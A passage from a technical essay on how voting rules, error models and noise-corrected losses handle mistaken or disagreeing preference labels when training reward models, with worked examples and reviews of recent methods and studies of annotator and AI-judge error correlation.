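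g = (1 − φ)/(1 + φ),

and it is exactly g ahead for neighbours in the true ranking. With n annotators, the chance that a majority gets a given pair wrong or ties is at most exp(−ng²/2), by a standard bound on sums of independent votes known as Hoeffding's inequality. K responses form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance of any mistake is at most

[K(K − 1)/2] × exp(−ng²/2).

If every pairwise majority is correct, together they form the true ranking, and every pairwise-majority rule returns it. At φ = 0.5, where g = 1/3, about 90 annotators are enough to recover a ranking of four responses with 95% reliability. About 120 are enough for nine responses, and about 210 for a hundred. Caragiannis and colleagues show that no rule can improve on this logarithmic growth.

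Plurality does far worse because it ranks the weakest responses by first-place votes, which they almost never receive. With nine responses and φ = 0.5, one of the bottom two comes first on about one ballot in 170, so plurality needs roughly 4,000 annotators to put those two in the right order with 95% reliability. Caragiannis and colleagues note that earlier work found plurality close to the best possible rule for identifying a single correct answer, but a reward model also needs to order the other responses.

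The advantage over Borda count is much smaller. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, for a fixed reliability, Borda count needs at most a number of votes proportional to K² log K, but this upper limit doesn't establish that it needs more than a logarithmic number. For three responses at φ = 0.5, a normal approximation suggests that Borda count needs about 14% more annotators than majority vote to separate two neighbours equally reliably, because Borda scores also vary with the random position of the third response.

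### When small errors overturn a majority

Kahng and colleagues use the same noise but give each annotator a separate true ranking. Pairwise majorities can then fail even when they are not close.

In the profile at the start of this section, 52% rank x, y, z and 48% rank y, z, x. Suppose φ = 0.5. The annotators who prefer x to y have them next to each other, so noise reverses that preference a third of the time. Those who prefer y to x have z in between, so noise reverses theirs only 24% of the time. The expected share of ballots with x above y is therefore

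0.52 × 0.667 + 0.48 × 0.238 = 0.461.

| Contest | Clean labels | Expected after noise |
|---|---|---|
| x over y | 52% | 46% |
| x over z | 52% | 56% |
| y over z | 100% | 67% |

The clean majorities give the order x, y, z, and the expected noisy majorities give y, x, z. Neither contains a cycle, so the winner under every pairwise-majority rule changes from x to y. The change becomes more likely with more annotators, since x keeps its majority over y about 16% of the time with 100 annotators and about 0.3% of the time with 1,000.

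Kahng and colleagues prove that such profiles exist for any φ between 0 and 1 and any number of responses from three up. In these profiles, the clean majorities' leads grow in proportion to the number of annotators, yet with enough annotators the noisy majorities almost certainly form a different ranking. At φ = 0.5, noise can overturn a majority of up to 61% with three responses and 74% with nine when ballots are arranged this way. At φ = 0.1, the limits are about 54% and 55%.

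A defender of pairwise majorities can reply that Borda count already put y first on the clean ballots, by 148 points to 104. Borda count keeps its winner under noise, but even without noise it did not choose the response that the other rules lose. The guarantee for Borda count assumes a large gap in Borda scores, whereas the theorem against pairwise-majority rules assumes large gaps in head-to-head votes. Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that the two theorems are therefore not directly comparable.

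The reply doesn't fully answer the objection. With three responses, Mallows noise never changes the expected Borda order, but it can change the expected majority order. A developer who wants x to win because most annotators prefer it still gets y. But the theorem concerns an unfavourable profile. On average across random profiles of three responses with a large panel, noise with φ = 0.1 changes the majority's choice between two given responses about 17% of the time and their Borda order about 15% of the time.

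The result also depends on errors being more common between neighbours. If random ballots replace some of the originals, the expected lead in every pair shrinks by the same fraction, so no expected majority changes direction. At ε = 0.1, expected support for x over y falls from 52% to 51.8%. With 1,000 annotators, x then loses its majority less than 1% of the time, and less often with a larger panel.

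### Stability in simulated elections

Copeland's rule was unstable in Heilman's simulations, but Kemeny's rule came much closer to Borda count's stability. Both Copeland's and Kemeny's rules always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists, so following pairwise majorities can't by itself explain most of Copeland's instability.

Random tie-breaking could explain much of Copeland's instability with three responses, and it may matter even more with four. With four responses, about 17.5% of large random elections have no Condorcet winner, and in those elections at least two responses tie for the highest Copeland score. Breaking these ties at random each time the ballots are counted would change the winner in at least 8.8% of all elections even without errors in the ballots, which is more than the whole gap between Copeland's rule and Borda count at ε = 0.01. This explanation is an inference,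 because Heilman doesn't state the tie-breaking method.

Random tie-breaking would also make the simulation a poor guide to reward modelling, because a Bradley–Terry fit to majority labels gives tied responses equal rewards. A few bad labels can still create or remove a tie, so the problem remains. Developers who need a single winner could break ties with a fixed second criterion, such as the size of the majorities, which Kemeny's rule uses to resolve a cycle of three.

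The theory of noise stability gives little guidance on which criterion to use. With three responses, rules that always elect a Condorcet winner differ only in how they resolve cycles. Nobody has conjectured which of these rules is the most stable. Heilman's conjecture about Borda count doesn't answer this, because Borda count can fail to elect a Condorcet winner.

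## The case for modelling annotators' errors

Plurality, Borda count and the pairwise-majority rules all give a careless annotator's ballot the same weight as a careful one's. They also treat labels on easy and hard comparisons alike. A developer who knows which annotators err, and on which comparisons, can discount the labels most likely to be wrong. On this view, the choice of voting rule matters less than a good model of the errors.

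### Weighting annotators by reliability

Suppose one of two responses is better, and before seeing any labels we think each is equally likely to be that one. Annotator i picks the wrong response with probability δᵢ, independently of the other annotators. Here δᵢ is the flip rate from before, with the added assumption that all annotators would have the same clean label.

By Bayes' rule, each label in favour of the first response multiplies the odds that it is better by (1 − δᵢ)/δᵢ, and each label against it divides the odds by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the first response is more likely to be better when the annotators who chose it have the larger total of

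wᵢ = log((1 − δᵢ)/δᵢ).

An annotator who errs 10% of the time has a weight of log 9, or 2.20. One who errs 30% of the time has a weight of 0.85, so two of them have a combined weight of 1.69. If both disagree with the more reliable annotator, the odds are still about 1.65 to 1 that the more reliable annotator is right. If a third annotator with a 30% error rate agreed with the two, their combined weight would rise to 2.54 and their answer would be more likely to be right.

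The weighted vote of the original three annotators always matches the best annotator's choice, so over many pairs it is right 90% of the time, compared with 87% for a simple majority. With two more annotators who err 30% of the time, the weighted vote differs from the best annotator's choice only when all four others disagree with it. It is then right 91.7% of the time overall, compared with 89.0% for a simple majority.

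Differences in annotators' reliability give a reason to weight their rankings unequally, which Majority is Stablest does not. But an annotator whose weight is large enough to decide the outcome alone becomes a dictator.

No rule is right more often than this weighted vote if the error rates are known and the annotators err independently. In practice, developers have to estimate the rates. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, prove that if the estimates are neither too high nor too low on average, a decision-maker gets, on average, the accuracy they expect. The paper also shows that using estimates instead of the true rates lowers accuracy only slightly on average, and that this loss hardly depends on the number of annotators.

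A particular bad estimate can still make decisions less accurate. In one of their examples, three sources are right 60%, 60% and 90% of the time, but the decision-maker believes the figures are 80%, 60% and 80%. Weights based on those beliefs give the same result as a simple majority, which is right 79% of the time, while the correct weights would be right 90% of the time.

An annotator who errs half the time gets a weight of zero. Anyone who errs more often gets a negative weight, so their label counts for the response they rejected. Bai and colleagues recommend ignoring such annotators instead, because a malicious one could exploit the negative weight by giving correct labels.

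### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Developers rarely know the right answers, so they can't count each annotator's mistakes. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way around this problem for medical records, in which different clinicians may record different answers for the same patient. Their procedure alternates between estimating the answers and the clinicians' error rates.

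Suppose three annotators label the same 100 pairs, with the following results.

| Who disagrees with the other two | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 64 |
| Annotator 1 | 6 |
| Annotator 2 | 6 |
| Annotator 3 | 24 |

For two-way labels with one error rate per annotator, the steps are:

1. Start with the vote shares as the probability that each response is better. The majority's choice gets a probability of 1 when all three agree and 2/3 when they split.
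2. Estimate each annotator's error rate by averaging, over all pairs, the probability that their label is wrong. This gives 14% for annotators 1 and 2, and 20% for annotator 3.
3. Convert these rates into log-odds weights and recalculate the probabilities. When annotator 3 disagrees with the others, the majority's choice now has a probability of 90%. When annotator 1 or 2 disagrees, it has 80%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

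In the next round, the estimated error rates are 8.7% for annotators 1 and 2 and 24.5% for annotator 3, and they eventually converge to 6.4% and 27.1%. No round makes the recorded labels less probable under the model, but in larger problems the procedure can stop at a solution that is not the best overall.

The method works because agreement rates contain information about accuracy. If two annotators err independently, then

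2 × (their agreement rate) − 1 = (1 − 2δ₁)(1 − 2δ₂).

In this example, annotators 1 and 2 agree on 88 pairs, and each agrees with annotator 3 on 70. These three agreement rates give three equations for the three unknown error rates. Two annotators would give only one equation for two unknowns, so an agreement rate of 73%, like that of the InstructGPT contractors, could come from two people who each err 16% of the time or from one who never errs and one who errs 27% of the time.

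Replacing every δ with 1 − δ leaves all the agreement rates unchanged, so the data can't rule out that everyone is usually wrong. Starting the procedure from the vote shares favours the solution in which the majority is usually right. The method also needs annotators who have labelled some of the same pairs, and it counts shared errors as accuracy. Dawid and Skene's original version estimates a separate error rate for each possible correct answer, which helps when an annotator's mistakes are mostly in one direction.

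### Correcting the loss

A developer can also build the flip rate into reward-model training. Let Δr be the first response's reward minus the second's. The Bradley–Terry model gives a probability of σ(Δr) that the clean label favours the first response. The recorded label favours it if the clean label does and no flip occurs, or if the clean label favours the other response and a flip occurs:

(1 − δ)σ(Δr) + δ(1 − σ(Δr)) = (1 − 2δ)σ(Δr) + δ.

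This probability always lies between δ and 1 − δ, so no recorded label is nearly impossible under the model. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability of the recorded label. Suppose the chosen response's reward is 5 lower than the rejected response's. The derivative of the ordinary loss with respect to the reward difference then has size 0.99, which pushes the difference strongly towards agreeing with the label. With δ = 0.1 the size is only 0.05, because under the model the label is probably a mistake.

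Another correction keeps the ordinary loss but adjusts it so that the flips cancel on average. Write ℓ(y) for the ordinary loss on the recorded label y, and ℓ(y′) for the loss on the opposite label. The corrected loss is

[(1 − δ)ℓ(y) − δℓ(y′)] / (1 − 2δ).

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version in which the two kinds of error can have different rates. We can check the single-rate version by averaging it over the recorded label when the clean label is y. The terms in ℓ(y′) cancel and the coefficient of ℓ(y) is [(1 − δ)² − δ²]/(1 − 2δ) = 1, so the average equals the loss on the clean label.

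For example, suppose the reward model scores the correct response 2 points higher than the other, so the loss on the clean label is 0.13. With δ = 0.1, the corrected loss is −0.12 when the recorded label is right and 2.38 when it is wrong. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, these average to 0.13.

The correction makes the loss more variable, because the gap between those two figures is the ordinary gap divided by 1 − 2δ. For the Bradley–Terry loss the ordinary gap is |Δr|, so the variance due to flips is

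δ(1 − δ)(Δr)² / (1 − 2δ)².

| Flip rate δ | Variance at a reward difference of 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.45 | 25 |
| 0.49 | 625 |

At δ = ½ the label contains no information about the clean one, and the correction would have to divide by zero.

### Why the correction does not replace the voting rule

The two loss corrections and the log-odds vote can give different answers even when all the error rates are known. Suppose again that the annotator who errs 10% of the time disagrees with the two who err 30% of the time. The response whose labels have the stronger pull when the two rewards are equal gets the higher reward.

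| Method | Weight of one label | Reliable annotator | Other two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds vote | log((1 − δ)/δ) | 2.20 | 1.69 |
| Corrected probability | 1 − 2δ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Unbiased corrected loss | 1/(1 − 2δ) | 1.25 | 5.00 |

The log-odds vote favours the reliable annotator's answer, the corrected probability gives a tie, and the unbiased loss favours the other two annotators' answer. The log-odds vote assumes there is one correct answer, while the other methods assume that clean labels can differ from person to person. The unbiased loss estimates the total that the clean labels would have given, counting each annotator once. Noise multiplies an annotator's average vote by 1 − 2δ, so the correction enlarges the votes of unreliable annotators. A developer therefore still has to decide what to aggregate.

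Correcting for a flip rate δ that is the same for every annotator widens the gaps between rewards but doesn't change their order, at least for full rankings and a model that can score each response freely. If a share p of annotators prefers one response to another, the unbiased loss replaces p with (p − δ)/(1 − 2δ). The sum of a response's corrected shares over all its rivals rises with its Borda score, so the fitted rewards follow the Borda order by the same argument as for uncorrected labels. A small penalty on large rewards keeps the fit finite if a corrected share falls outside the range from 0 to 1.

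An error model makes more difference when the errors are uneven. In the profile where 52% of annotators rank x, y, z and 48% rank y, z, x, Mallows noise with φ = 0.5 gave y an expected majority over x. A developer who knows φ can correct this by counting a recorded preference between x and y as 3.89 votes when the two are neighbours on the ballot, and as 0.78 votes when z is between them. Each ballot then contributes, on average, one vote for the response its annotator actually preferred, and x regains its lead of 52 to 48.

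So the failure that Kahng and colleagues proved for pairwise-majority rules can be avoided if the noise is known, but avoiding it can take many annotators. The large weights add so much variance that x would need about 17,000 annotators to come out ahead with 95% reliability. If the clean majority for x were 60%, which the noise also overturns, about 700 would be enough.

All these calculations assume that the error rate is known. The labels on a single pair aren't enough to estimate it, because the Bradley–Terry model already allows for disagreement. If 70% of annotators choose the first response, the clean preference may be 70% with no errors, or 83% with a flip rate of 20%. Distinguishing the two requires further information, such as repeated labels from the same annotators, a few labels known to be correct, or an assumption about where errors occur.

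### Methods for errors that vary between examples

Several recent methods try to estimate which labels are wrong without assuming one flip rate for the whole dataset. The most direct is the loss that *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes for direct preference optimisation. It uses the corrected probability above, but with a separate flip rate for each pair. A logistic model predicts that rate from the lengths of the responses, their improbability under the language model, and the gap between their current rewards. After a warm-up period, training alternates between the flip model and the language model, much as Dawid and Skene's procedure alternates between error rates and answers. A pair with an estimated flip rate of exactly 50% has no effect on the language model, and if the rate is higher, the method trains towards the response that the annotator rejected.

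Xu and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Pythia-1B, against ordinary direct preference optimisation and four variants, three of them designed for noisy labels. They flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels and measured how often the model gave the higher reward to the preferred response in a clean test pair. With 40% of labels flipped in UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 scored, the new method was right on 70.8% of test pairs and the best alternative on 54.1%. On a second dataset, HH_Golden, the figures were 98.8% and 62.0%. At the same noise level, the method also beat the best alternative by 12 to 14 points on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

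These flips were unusually easy to predict because the researchers generated them with another logistic model, which flipped every pair whose score exceeded a threshold. They restricted their method's input to the lengths, but its accuracy on UltraFeedback was higher with 40% of labels flipped than with 10% (67.2%). This suggests that the method had learned to reverse a regular pattern, which real mistakes may not follow. On the original UltraFeedback labels, it beat the best alternative by 2.3 points, and judges preferred its responses about as often as those from ordinary training.

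*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds each reward from about a thousand non-negative factors instead of estimating flip rates. Each response activates some of the factors, and one set of weights, shared by the whole dataset, determines how much each factor adds to the reward. The priors favour values near zero, so the model should drop factors that reflect accidental patterns in the labels, including annotators' fondness for long answers.

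The researchers compared the new method with ordinary Bradley–Terry training, averages over several reward models and other methods for making reward models more robust. With the new method, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 unaltered comparisons from Unified-Feedback correctly predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training and 71.6% for the best alternative. When the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels, the figures were 71.8%, 66.0% and 71.1%. With 400,000 comparisons and the same noise, one alternative did slightly better than the new method, at 75.3% to 75.1%.

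This evidence is more realistic because the labels were unaltered, but it doesn't show that the improvement came from handling errors, because a method that generally reduces overfitting would have a similar effect. More specific evidence comes from a test set in which the worse responses are deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and reward on that set fell from 0.49 with ordinary training to 0.12.

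*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces another approach, SelectiveRM, which assumes that similar responses deserve similar labels. It scores single responses that annotators have marked good or bad, not pairs. It uses optimal transport, a way of matching two collections with the least total mismatch, to match labelled responses with the model's predictions. The mismatch is larger when the texts differ in meaning or the label differs from the prediction. Matching everything would force the model to fit the incorrect labels too, so SelectiveRM matches only a chosen fraction and leaves out the labels that fit worst with predictions for similar texts. In the experiments, the best fraction was roughly one minus the noise rate, which a developer would first have to estimate.

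CleanRM, from some of the same researchers, also scores single responses, but it relies on a small set of clean labels. A network estimates two error rates for each response: the chance that annotators mark it bad if it is good, and the chance that they mark it good if it is bad. Reversing the estimated errors gives a guess at the clean labels. CleanRM adjusts the error rates, again using optimal transport, until the texts paired with these guesses resemble the clean set as closely as possible. It then trains the reward model with the unbiased corrected loss.

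Pan and colleagues compared CleanRM with 20 other methods for noisy labels, including SelectiveRM, on three datasets. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, with probabilities that depended on another reward model's predictions. On HelpSteer, a set of responses that people rated for helpfulness, CleanRM's rewards explained 34% of the variation in the clean test labels (an R² of 0.343). SelectiveRM reached 0.286, and ordinary training did worse than always predicting the average label. Replacing CleanRM's individual error rates with a single rate lowered R² to 0.100. Keeping the individual rates but using the corrected probability instead of the unbiased loss lowered it to 0.232. CleanRM had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, but other methods had lower average absolute errors on each.

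The table compares ordinary training, the best alternative in the same experiment and the new method. The rows use different data and noise, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method and test | Ordinary training | Best alternative | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: UltraFeedback, unaltered | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| Xu and colleagues: UltraFeedback, 40% flipped | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
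| Duan and colleagues: Unified-Feedback, unaltered | 68.8% | 71.6% | 74.2% |
| Duan and colleagues: Unified-Feedback, 25% flipped | 66.0% | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| SelectiveRM: HelpSteer, flipped (R²) | 0.087 | 0.275 | 0.308 |
| CleanRM: HelpSteer, flipped (R²) | −0.187 | 0.291 | 0.343 |

The reward-model results for SelectiveRM and CleanRM come only from experiments with artificially flipped labels. Both studies treated the datasets' original labels as correct, so experts had not separately checked CleanRM's clean labels. Both methods also improved the safety of language models trained with their rewards. For CleanRM, the share of safe responses to one set of adversarial prompts rose from 67% with ordinary training to 79%, but the reward models behind these figures also learned from flipped labels. None of the four papers compares its method with collecting more labels per example and taking a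 majority vote.

### When a minority looks like a mistake

The main objection to error models is that a label can be unusual without being wrong. In the example with 100 pairs, Dawid and Skene's procedure estimated annotator 3's error rate at 27%. The same table could come from three people who never make mistakes, two of whom have similar tastes. The procedure would still reduce annotator 3's weight to about a third of either colleague's, and annotator 3 would lose every disagreement with them.

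Assuming a uniform flip rate can also erase a minority's preference. Suppose a developer assumes a flip rate of δ = 0.2, but nobody errs and 15% of annotators prefer the second response. With this flip rate, error alone would make at least 20% of labels favour that response, so fitting the model attributes the whole minority to noise and pushes the two rewards as far apart as possible.

The newer methods carry the same risk. SelectiveRM discards labels that contradict the predictions for similar responses, so it could also discard the labels of a consistent minority. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on clean labels being more consistent than noisy ones. The CleanRM paper illustrates noise with two reasonable replies, one offering practical help and the other empathy. It supposes that the true preference is for practical help, so it treats annotators who value empathy more as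 a source of error, though many people would say those annotators simply have different values.

Defenders of error models can reply that ordinary voting rules also rest on assumptions about minorities. Weighting annotators equally is right for finding a correct answer only if they all err equally often. Using majority labels discards the minority's judgement on every pair, whatever the reasons for it. With an explicit model, a developer can at least see what is treated as error and test that assumption.

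One way to tell random errors from unusual preferences is to ask annotators to label some pairs again. If annotator 3 made independent random errors 27% of the time, their two sets of labels would agree on only about 61% of pairs. Someone with firm but unusual preferences would give the same labels nearly every time. A consistent annotator may still have misunderstood the instructions, so the developer would also need to ask for reasons. If the disagreement reflects taste, the model can estimate separate preferences for each group and keep the error rate for labels that people change the second time.

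This reply is strongest when the task has a checkable answer. In another example from the CleanRM paper, a user asks to reschedule something for 10 AM and one response changes the time to 2 PM. An annotator who prefers that response has almost certainly made a mistake. When the choice is between practical help and empathy, clean labels only record the preferences of the people who wrote them. If a developer corrects everyone else's labels to match, those people decide which preferences count as errors.

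## Do annotators err independently and at equal rates?

Heilman and others use a noise model in which errors occur independently across votes, usually at the same rate for every annotator and every pair of responses. Recent measurements suggest that neither assumption holds, and violating them affects some voting rules more than others.

### What the published noise rates measure

In their paper on SelectiveRM, Pan and colleagues estimated the share of noisy labels in five public datasets.

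| Dataset | Source of labels | Number of labels | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The researchers used Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with the prediction of a classifier that did not train on that example. It flags labels that contradict a confident prediction, and the share of labels flagged is the noise estimate. Like the error models discussed earlier, Cleanlab can count a consistent minority's taste as error. If most annotators make the same mistake, the classifier learns it, and Cleanlab flags the correct labels.

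The very high rates for HH-RLHF and SHP are probably also due to Pan and colleagues' method scoring single responses, when both datasets record comparisons (HH-RLHF from Anthropic's annotators, SHP from votes on Reddit comments). The 321,600 labels for HH-RLHF are exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in its training set, which suggests that the researchers labelled every chosen response good and every rejected one bad. A middling response would then be labelled good when paired with a poor one and bad when paired with an excellent one. Both labels are correct, but a classifier given only the response has to contradict one of them.

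Other evidence suggests that the error rate in HH-RLHF is below 39%. If random errors had reversed 39% of its comparisons, no model could predict more than 61% of the recorded choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained a small reward model on this dataset, and its accuracy stayed above 61% even when Wu swapped 30% of the training labels. Wu also notes that the dataset's researchers agreed with its annotators 63% of the time. If both groups were trying to report the same clean labels and erred independently at the same rate, that rate would be about 25%. It would be lower if some of the disagreement came from differences in taste.

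### Asking the same people twice

Asking the same person to label a comparison twice separates their own inconsistency from disagreement between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal facts about them. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and chose the same response 68% of the time. Someone who errs independently at rate δ on each occasion repeats a label with probability 1 − 2δ(1 − δ), so 68% corresponds to a δ of 20%.

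The error rate seems to depend on the pair. Participants chose the same response again 74% of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", which implies flip rates of 15% and 29%. With 46 comparisons in one group and 29 in the other, the difference could be due to chance. The implied rates may also be too high, because a participant who switched to "about the same" counted as inconsistent.

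Errors on close pairs do more damage to a reward model than errors on clear-cut ones. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of HH-RLHF pairs with the largest reward margins, the model's preference reversed on 23% of pairs. Swapping the 30% with the smallest margins reversed it on 40%, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random (44%).

Annotators rarely notice a wrong label afterwards. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between two responses and then explained their choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the rejected response as the chosen one. People missed the swap in 91% of these 200 trials. Asking people to justify their labels is therefore a poor way to find wrong ones, though the experiment doesn't measure how many labels are wrong.

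Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If their inconsistency were only random error, removing them should have little effect on a large group's verdict, so either they erred mostly in one direction or they held different views from the rest. Some verdicts also changed by chance, since removing anyone from a close vote can reverse it.

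### Causes that annotators share

Annotators usually work from the same instructions, so an ambiguous phrase can mislead many of them at once. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an earlier finding that rewording the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), even though they had confirmed that the task was the same. The paper's own study of ten annotators and 650 items gave similar results. Some of the agreement between annotators who share one wording may therefore come from the wording itself.

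Repeated labels from the same annotator don't reveal this kind of error. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Each annotator can label consistently while answering a different question from the other.

The effect of response length on annotator error is harder to assess. Xu and colleagues include length in their model of label flips because they assume, without measuring it, that longer responses demand more of an annotator's attention. When Wu swapped half the training labels at random, which left no information about preferences, the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A reward model can therefore learn to give longer answers higher rewards without getting this from annotators, so such a tendency is weak evidence about annotators themselves. Pan and colleagues attribute inconsistent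 labels to fatigue, but they don't measure it either. A direct test of fatigue would compare the same annotators' error rates early and late in a session.

The clearest example of a shared cause of error is a software fault. Wu reports that a scoring bug affected UltraFeedback, and that correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. Someone found the bug by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

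### How many independent labels a panel is worth

Suppose each of n annotators errs at the same rate, and any two of them have errors with correlation r. The variance of their average error is then 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if they erred independently. The panel's average is therefore as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent annotators, a figure known as the effective panel size. Five labels at r = 0.25 are worth 5/2 = 2.5 independent ones. Twenty-five are worth about 3.6, and no number of labels at that correlation is worth more than four.

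The best measurements of r come from AI judges, because researchers can run many of them on questions with reference answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested several panels of judges on 400 comparisons from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested another panel on 1,000 RewardBench items.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective size | Majority correct |
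|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues: frontier and open-weight | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% |

The three models from different companies made the same mistakes at 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Adding weaker models to the frontier panel doubled its effective size but raised its accuracy by only 1.5 points. A larger effective size means the judges' errors overlap less, not that each judge errs less often.

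Some of this correlation could arise because every judge errs more often on difficult questions. That alone would not violate the theory, which only requires errors to be independent for a given pair. Kohli tested this explanation on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labelled by 100 people. The average error correlation among the nine models was 0.39. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among questions on which people disagreed to a similar extent, and the correlation fell to 0.06. Human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find hard, but this evidence suggests that difficulty explains little of the correlation.

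On those questions the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent errors would have given about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes independent errors, did slightly worse than a simple majority, at 70.7%. Across four datasets, none of the methods with stable results closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority's accuracy and that expected from independent judges.

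Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, but this doesn't show that people are considerably more independent than the models. Kohli drew the ten labels at random from each question's pool of 100, so the simulated annotators are independent on any given question by construction. The estimate reflects how much human disagreement varies between questions and doesn't measure mistakes that people share on the same question.

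A single correlation can also hide errors shared by a subgroup of judges. Hossain and colleagues simulated these by reversing the reference answer on pairs where judges sensitive to the order of the responses already favoured the other one. As the share of reversed answers rose to 20%, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the apparent effective size rose from 3.4 to 6.0. But only 79% of the choices with the strongest majorities were correct. Ranking choices by their support outside the subgroup raised this by 2.3 points.

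### What shared errors do to a vote

In the extreme case, a single cause, such as a bug that swaps the two responses, reverses every label on a pair. Any rule that treats the responses symmetrically then reverses its outcome, whatever the votes were. If this happens with probability q, majority vote, a two-tier vote and a single annotator all change their outcome with probability q.

If independent errors occur as well, and would change a rule's outcome with probability p on their own, the total probability of a change is

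q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p.

At ε = 0.01, p is 4.5% for majority vote and about 13% for the two-tier vote with 51 groups. Adding a shared reversal with q = 5% raises these to 9% and 17%. Majority vote is still better, but no symmetric rule can now bring p below 5%.

With three or more responses, reversing every ballot also reverses the Borda ranking and the ranking from pairwise majorities, but it doesn't always change the plurality winner. In the profile of 19 annotators, A had both the most first places and the most last places, so it would win under plurality either way. This happens only because plurality doesn't count how many annotators put A last.

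A shared cause can also push errors in one direction without affecting every annotator. Suppose that 1% of the annotators who prefer the shorter of two responses choose the longer one instead. In a panel of 10,000 whose preferences are coin tosses, this changes about 50 labels. Random errors at δ = 0.005 change as many labels, but they partly cancel, so they change the majority's choice only 4.5% of the time. Fifty errors in the same direction move the lead by 100 votes, which is as large as a typical lead, and change the majority's choice 34% of the time. The effect grows with more annotators, because the shift is proportional to n and the typical lead only to √n.

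Majority vote is the *least* stable against errors of this kind among balanced rules under which an extra vote never hurts the response it supports. Under such a rule, the errors can only turn a win for the shorter response into a win for the longer one, so the chance of a changed outcome is the longer response's new chance of winning minus one-half. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no balanced rule gives a slightly favoured response a better chance of winning than majority vote does. In the example, a two-tier vote with 101 groups of 99 annotators would change its outcome about 29% of the time, and a rule that follows a single annotator would do so 0.5% of the time. Majority vote is very sensitive to a small lean in the labels, whether the lean comes from real preferences or from a shared mistake.

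### When error rates differ between pairs

Now suppose errors are independent again, but their rate may vary. Flipping each vote on a pair with probability δ multiplies the pair's expected margin (the share in favour minus the share against) by 1 − 2δ.

If the error rate δ is the same for every pair and below one-half, each majority keeps its direction. The Borda order also stays the same, because a response's Borda score is a constant plus half the sum of its margins. Both results require a large panel. At δ = 0.2, a developer needs roughly 2.8 times as many annotators to measure a close margin as reliably as it could without errors.

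Different rates on different pairs can change the Borda order. In the table, the scores are average Borda points per annotator.

| Labels | A over B | A over C | B over C | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 55% | 60% | 90% | 1.15 | 1.35 | 0.50 |
| 20% flips on every pair | 53% | 56% | 74% | 1.09 | 1.21 | 0.70 |
| 40% flips on B–C only | 55% | 60% | 58% | 1.15 | 1.03 | 0.82 |

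The majorities give the order A, B, C in every row. Borda count puts B first until the errors on B–C remove most of B's large lead over C, and then it puts A first. In this example the errors move Borda count towards the Condorcet winner, but they can also move it away. If the clean shares were 55% for A over B, 90% for A over C and 70% for B over C, A would win the Borda count by 1.45 to 1.15, and a 40% flip rate on A–C alone would put B ahead by 1.15 to 1.13.

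A 40% flip rate on the clearest comparison is not very realistic, since the retest study suggests that people err less on clear pairs. At the rates the study implies, 29% on the two close pairs and 15% on B–C, B would still win the Borda count in the table, by 1.26 to 1.06. Rates like these would change the order only if the scores were already close. For example, if A's clean share against C were 82.5%, A would lead B by 1.375 to 1.35 on the clean labels and trail it very slightly on the noisy ones.

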